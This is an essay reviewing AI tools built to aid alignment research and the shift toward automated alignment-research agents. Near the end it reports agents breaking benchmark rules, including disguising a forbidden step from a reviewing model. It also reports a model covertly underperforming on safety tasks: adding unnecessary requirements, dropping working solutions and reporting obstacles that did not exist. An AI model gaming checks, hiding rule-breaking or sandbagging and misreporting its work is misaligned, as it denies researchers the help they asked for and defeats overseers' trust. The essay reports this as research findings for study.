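Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and its analysis includes the Alignment & Safety teams' use of Claude to build visual displays of their data. This is close to METR's example of work that gets faster without becoming much more valuable. Anthropic sells Claude, so its employees' use of it is unsurprising.

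Individual accounts describe alignment research more directly. According to a note in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the team used AI to find literature, which the researchers then read. AI also polished the writing, drafted sections (mostly appendices), helped with ideas, and ran experiments under supervision. These uses cover much of what respondents wanted in 2022, but the note doesn't name any tools.

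Theorists have had less help. In 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether anyone was using models for theoretical safety work. (Agent foundations is the part of conceptual research that looks for mathematical definitions of things like agency.) One researcher replied that a colleague tried to give a language model a task about once a day. The researcher said models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts that bore on the problem and sometimes combining them to complete a technical proof. On anything new they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. The researcher added that Claude Code had recently begun to speed up the team's programming dramatically, though its taste was mediocre.

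When someone asked whether the newest models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, were any different, the answer was that it was too early to tell, but that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well. This matches Demski's experience two years earlier, when models helped him with programming and not with theory. By this account, the team mainly uses general-purpose assistants to find known results, which is also what the ARD, the alignment chatbots and Elicit were meant to do.

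### The aids side by side

The table marks the evidence for each aid as measured, stated by the builder, or anecdotal.

| Aid | Builder | Year | Intended user | Evidence of use | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Dataset | AI Safety Camp team, then AISafety.info volunteers | 2022 | Alignment researchers and tool builders | Stated: OpenAI, Anthropic, Stampy. Measured: conflicting download counts | Public copy dates from 2023; Corm is reusing the code |
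| AlignmentSearch | Three McGill students | 2023 | Newcomers | Anecdotal: one short test | AISafety.info built its chatbot on it |
| AISafety.info chatbot | Volunteers | 2023 | Newcomers, and researchers new to a topic | Anecdotal: notes on recordings, without totals | Running in March 2026, short of money |
| Elicit | Ought, then Elicit | By 2021 | Researchers in general | Stated: about 8% of users from nearby communities in 2022. Measured: three policy publications | Commercial product, mainly for life sciences |
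| Interactive Composition Explorer | Ought | 2022 | Programmers | Measured: 549 stars and 68 forks on GitHub | Last code change in April 2025 |
| LessWrong chat window | Lightcone | 2024 | LessWrong readers and authors | Anecdotal: testers' plans | Small trial; prototype later offered on request |
| JargonBot | Lightcone | 2024 | Readers of technical posts | No approval rate at launch | Automatic drafting switched off soon after launch |
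| LessWrong editor for agents | Lightcone | 2026 | Authors with their own assistants | Anecdotal: authors' comments on the policy | In use |
| Scry | ExoPriors | By 2026 | Researchers with their own agents | Anecdotal: first users' tests | Now a general search service |
| Loom | janus | By 2023 | Users of base models | Anecdotal: janus's own account and a reader's trial | Old public version; remake for Obsidian |
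| Thibodeau's research assistant | Thibodeau and contributors | 2024 | Alignment researchers | Stated: private testing planned | Outcome not public |
| Safety paper database | Corm | 2026 | People starting safety projects | Anecdotal: Corm's own project | Growing, with forum posts to come |

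## Why few of them became central to research practice

Low use could have several causes, and each would have affected a different set of tools. Weak models would have limited tools that reason more than tools that only search. Poor upkeep would have hurt volunteer projects but not those with paid staff. The table shows which causes could apply to which tools. Its last column marks tools that mainly searched and summarised, although researchers said they gained most from conversation and criticism.

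| Aid | Weak models | Better general assistants | Poor upkeep | Aimed at newcomers | Secrecy | Search instead of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Dataset | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AISafety.info chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elicit | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| LessWrong chat window | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| The ARD team's private tools | Probably | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | Unknown |
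| Loom | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Competition from general assistants and the lack of criticism apply to most of the tools and corpora, which makes it hard to test whether either was a cause. The most informative cases are those where few of the other causes apply. Elicit had money, staff and current data, and it was not secret. The Alignment Research Dataset (ARD) needed no language model, and anyone could download it.

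### Weak models and better rivals

The models of 2022 and 2023 were poor at expert argument, and theorists report that newer models still are. In 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *LLMs for Alignment Research* that Claude's reasoning was "based more on vibes than logic". Two years later, the theorists quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* found models almost always useless for anything new. No tool built on such models could have contributed seriously to conceptual work, however good its interface.

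The 2022 survey team suspected that researchers were partly to blame. It expected most of them to underrate GPT-3, because people who dismissed the model had often spent little time with it or written bad prompts. The team therefore asked respondents how long they had spent generating text with GPT models. Lack of practice may explain some early scepticism, but not the 2026 testimony, which comes from a team that tries to hand work to a model about once a day.

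Weak reasoning also can't explain why tools for finding literature stayed marginal. Search requires much less of a model, and it is what theorists find today's general models most useful for. If weak models were the reason, researchers would have avoided ChatGPT and Claude too, but they use both.

One commenter on Demski's essay thought that models failed experts because the small field supplies little training data, and that AISafety.info's chatbot partly solved this by retrieving articles. Retrieval can supply missing facts, such as Paul Christiano's published view of interpretability, but it can't make a model better at judging whether that view is right, which was closer to what Demski wanted.

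The chatbots competed with general assistants from the start. When the McGill students launched AlignmentSearch in 2023, they expected people to ask whether it was just a worse Bing. They answered that it was a very specialised Bing with a slightly weaker model, but better at finding relevant passages on alignment. That advantage shrank as general assistants became able to search repeatedly, open forum threads and process hundreds of pages at once.

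Much of what happened later fits the idea that general-purpose assistants took over. Theorists now look things up with general models, Corm had Claude build a new database of papers, and LessWrong lets authors bring their own agents. A reader of the EA Forum post announcing the AISafety.info chatbot asked whether other projects had superseded it.

There is little sign, though, that AlignmentSearch or the ARD ever had many users, so general assistants probably did more to discourage people from starting new aids or repairing old ones than to draw researchers away from existing ones. The reader who asked about superseding projects wanted a similar bot for unjournal.org and was considering hiring a specialist to build it, so demand for specialised chatbots had not disappeared.

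The ARD team foresaw the competition in 2022 and expected to keep up by adapting each new model quickly. The AISafety.info chatbot is the best public test of that expectation, though different people ran it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the bot launched nine months later on the older GPT-3.5-turbo and was still using it more than a year after GPT-4's release.

A programmer can connect a new model in an afternoon if the budget covers its higher price, but the volunteers were short of both time and money. Elicit, which has paid engineers, has kept changing its models and methods since 2022. The team's plan was therefore reasonable, but it assumed a permanent staff that the volunteer projects never had.

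### Keeping them running

The clearest evidence of poor upkeep comes from people who tried to use the tools and couldn't. Some time after AlignmentSearch launched, a visitor who asked it a question got an error about an incorrect API key, the password that lets a program call OpenAI's models. One of the people involved explained that the key had been cancelled and directed visitors to AISafety.info's newer bot, which had its own key.

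Another reader, who had come to catch up with the field, reported a "page not found" error under the same announcement and asked whether the site was still active. One of the students assumed they meant AlignmentSearch, which was working, but the broken link led to aisafety.world, a separate site. Someone contacted its creators, and the page came back. Newcomers had to deal with several small sites that had similar names but different owners, and the person answering questions about one could not fix another.

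Complaints about old material were more serious, because a chatbot with outdated sources still appears to work. One user asked whether the AISafety.info bot was up to date after noticing that the dataset listed as its source had not changed and that the bot couldn't browse the web for sites it didn't cover.

The builders' own accounts also support this. When asked shortly after launch, the McGill students said they had no plans beyond thinking of features and adding them as fast as possible. They had been too pressed for time to work out how to bring in collaborators. In the comments on Demski's essay, Jacques Thibodeau said he had been concentrating on technical alignment research since the two last spoke. He intended to spend much more time on the tools in the coming months and asked for safety-minded software engineers, saying he needed all the help he could get.

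Builders who were also researchers could not easily avoid this conflict. People who know how alignment research works usually want to do it, and repairing a program that collects articles takes time away from that. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who led the ARD paper, is now at Anthropic and is an author of its August 2026 study of automated researchers. The volunteer who maintains the ARD's code puts other projects first.

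Upkeep was necessary but not enough to make a tool central to research. Tools with paid staff stayed online. Elicit is still growing, and Lightcone's developers keep LessWrong's tools working. But Elicit did not become central to conceptual alignment research, and LessWrong's chat window stalled because each message cost money, even though there were developers to maintain it.

### Newcomers and secrecy

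The chatbots may have failed with researchers because their builders designed them for newcomers. If so, researchers should have welcomed a version made for them, and the design should show a focus on newcomers, which it does. ArthurB's bounty was for a bot that would take new people past common misunderstandings. When a tester suggested developing this further, the students planned a slider for the user's level of expertise. Beginners would get longer answers that assumed less knowledge, and suggested questions that led them through the usual mistakes one by one. The students said the bot could handle a surprising range of advanced discussion, within limits.

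There is little evidence about the version for researchers. Demski, a researcher, said in April 2024 that he would be quite excited to try the AISafety.info bot running on Claude 3, since it was the sort of thing his essay called for. He had no instructions of his own that he liked and thought the bot should come with good ones built in. He suggested perhaps offering a choice of several, because a researcher learning a subject needs different instructions from one trying to extend it. A developer sent him the private version, but he doesn't appear to have reported how it went. His interest suggests that at least one researcher would have used a bot with better settings, but the team offered that bot only to people who asked for a link, and most researchers probably never heard of it.

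Only the chatbots were aimed at newcomers, so that focus doesn't explain why few of the other tools became central to research. It also doesn't explain why newcomers showed little interest in the chatbots, with many leaving almost immediately in the summer of 2024.

Secrecy probably made the private tools less used than public ones of similar quality, but no one can check this because the ARD team released neither its tools nor any record of their use. The public tools also reached few researchers, so publishing the private ones would probably not have been enough to make them central. Secrecy may still have done harm by limiting how many people could report faults or offer help.

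The AISafety.info team kept one version behind a private link to protect its budget, not because it had the same policy. With more money for model use, it could have opened that version to everyone.

### Search when people wanted criticism

In the 2022 survey, researchers reported getting most of their insights from conversation, but many tool builders gave them search and summaries. If this mismatch explains why few of the tools became central to research, we would expect aids for criticism to have attracted more interest than aids for search, and researchers to have turned to colleagues when they got stuck.

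Several survey answers support this. One respondent got little out of other people's writing and thought it would work much better to have someone sit down and explain it. Another guessed that they liked collaboration so much because they had trouble telling whether an idea was good. A third was interested in a tool that turns outlines into posts, but only if it expanded an argument until it was clear whether it worked, and repaired it if it didn't. This respondent feared a "Clever Arguer" that would fill the gaps as convincingly as possible.

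That last comment also shows why few people built such aids. In 2022, a program could expand an outline into fluent prose, but it could not find and repair the flawed step in an argument about deceptive AI, and the 2026 testimony suggests this is still not possible. Criticism is therefore scarce partly because the models are not good enough at it, and they also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

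There is also evidence against the mismatch. Respondents spent a great deal of time reading and asked for better search. One said it would save a lot of time to find out whether someone had already thought about the same thing under different names, which is the task embeddings suit best. A good search tool could therefore have become part of research practice. General assistants have since met much of that need.

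### Software that did catch on

A purpose-built program can become standard in the field, as evaluation software has. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released Inspect as free software in May 2024. Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks, scores its answers and keeps detailed logs. It can also give the model a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can run code without doing damage.

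By mid-2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect and other governments had adopted it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A METR staff member called it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Its companion collection, Inspect Evals, held over 200 ready-made tests, up from the roughly 90 its maintainers reported on Manifund in September 2025. UK AISI also lists programs that other organisations built on Inspect, including Anthropic's Petri and Transluce's Docent, a tool for searching agent transcripts.

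Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, had written its own evaluation software and run tens of thousands of test samples on it, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it saw no point in every group building its own secure sandboxes. It switched even though it preferred a stricter programming style than Inspect's and expected to lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features, and spend weeks converting old tests.

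Apollo also trusted the people behind Inspect. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and many features Apollo requested were ready the next morning. Apollo expected them to maintain the software for at least a few more years. Alignment researchers could not expect the same of the chatbots' developers, who were students and volunteers.

Inspect had paid maintainers and a clearer task. A test either runs or crashes, and researchers can compare its score with one from other software. Every group that tests agents also needs sandboxes, logs and a way to share tests, so Inspect becomes more valuable as more groups adopt it, whereas a chatbot's answers don't depend on how many other people use it.

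A stronger Claude or GPT competes with literature chatbots but gives evaluation software something new to test. For example, an add-on for the evaluation framework Inspect runs Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex inside it.

Inspect is an imperfect comparison because it was made for programmers testing models, who had no established commercial assistant to turn to instead, and its first user was the institute that paid for it. It is also conventional software, while most of the aids in the table depended on a language model's judgement. The METR remark comes from UK AISI's own announcement, and the institute had no reason to include unhappy users there. TransformerLens, a library for looking inside models, suggests that a government budget isn't essential. Neel Nanda wrote it because the existing software frustrated him, and it became a basic tool of interpretability research. He needed it himself,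 so its faults interrupted his own work.

The evidence favours different causes for different aids. The corpus and the chatbots were poorly maintained, and general assistants then made repairing them seem pointless. Aids to thinking were held back mainly because models could not supply the criticism researchers wanted, and they still cannot. The focus on newcomers mattered only for the chatbots. Secrecy is the least supported explanation, mainly because the people who could test it have published so little.

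### From aids to automated researchers

In 2025 and 2026 the most visible AI help for alignment research shifted from tools that researchers consult to agents that run experiments. Joe Carlsmith gave a general reason for this in April 2025, arguing that making superintelligent AI safe may take an enormous amount of work, that AI could soon speed up the building of more capable systems, and that human alignment researchers are slow and few. He suggested aiming first for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

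*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an open-source agent that fixes a model's safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that already help to build their successors could also help to align them. Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

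The most detailed study so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, from August 2026. It covers ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, invented claims, privacy violations and hidden uncertainty. Most of the work used small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the agents three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure and measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a new training method covered:

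closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall.

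A run went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. A second model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
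4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it. A method failed if the model got significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agents posted the result on a shared forum and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and with Petri, which has a model play out difficult conversations with the system under test. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned to only one benchmark did not generalise this way, so the result depends on having several good tests for each failure.

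For comparison, 28 people contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but they submitted once and never saw a score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

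The contest favoured the agents, and Chen and his co-authors say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. A person whose method left one benchmark unchanged got zero and could not try again, while an agent in the same position could revise its method in the next round. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

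The headline figures exaggerate the difference further. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 65% to 70%.

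Even so, the agents were cheap. At about $4 an hour each for the model, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the graphics chips. One researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did not differ detectably from 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Checks of 1,601 attempts found 39 in which the agent broke the rules. In most, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewing model. Through a lucky resubmission, one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The researchers excluded all 39 from the reported results and warn that an agent trying harder to hide its cheating would be more difficult to catch.

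This success provides little direct evidence about conceptual research, because the researchers chose failures that people had already defined and learned to measure. The agents never had to decide what deception is or whether the benchmarks captured it. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Much conceptual research is hard for people to supervise, and Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because errors pass unnoticed.

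The indirect benefit could be larger. Carlsmith thinks automated experimenters could test ways of overseeing AI and detecting deception, and that better oversight would make it safer to automate conceptual work. The August study leaves people to choose and build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. If that arrangement spreads, conceptual researchers would have more influence over experiments, because a poor definition of deception would misdirect five agents for two days.

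### What a purpose-built aid can still add

Carlsmith gives two practical reasons why AI might do alignment research badly even if it is capable of doing it well. The field is young, so there are few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Models also do best on tasks for which people have built the right interfaces and supporting software and worked out the faults in training. Commercial developers have strong reasons to do this work for programming but few reasons to do it for arguments about the goals of future AI systems. This is the best argument for purpose-built aids, and the ARD team made much the same argument in 2022.

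In the August study, agents working on the same failure mostly settled on the approach that dominated published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Two further runs, which accepted only methods that a model judged novel, did at least as well on the benchmarks. Under Petri, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These results suggest that a well-kept collection of literature might give agents more unusual ideas to start from if it included forum posts, along with the comments and failed experiments that the ARD lacked.

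General assistants may also be less reliable for safety research than for other work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a November 2026 post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its flagship model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when a coding task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary requirements, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

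IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the same research, describes paired tasks that had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap between them. When OpenAI excluded every case in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell from 6 points to 0.75. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to obstruct safety research and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives the model never wrote down.

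When an assistant does less than it could, a researcher might conclude that the experiment is impossible. A purpose-built aid running on the same model would have the same fault. One OpenAI researcher got no results for days while using GPT-6 Astra to evaluate sabotage by models, then made quick progress after switching to another model. An aid that made switching easy, as AISafety.info's private version did, and ran the same task on two models would have revealed the problem on the first day.
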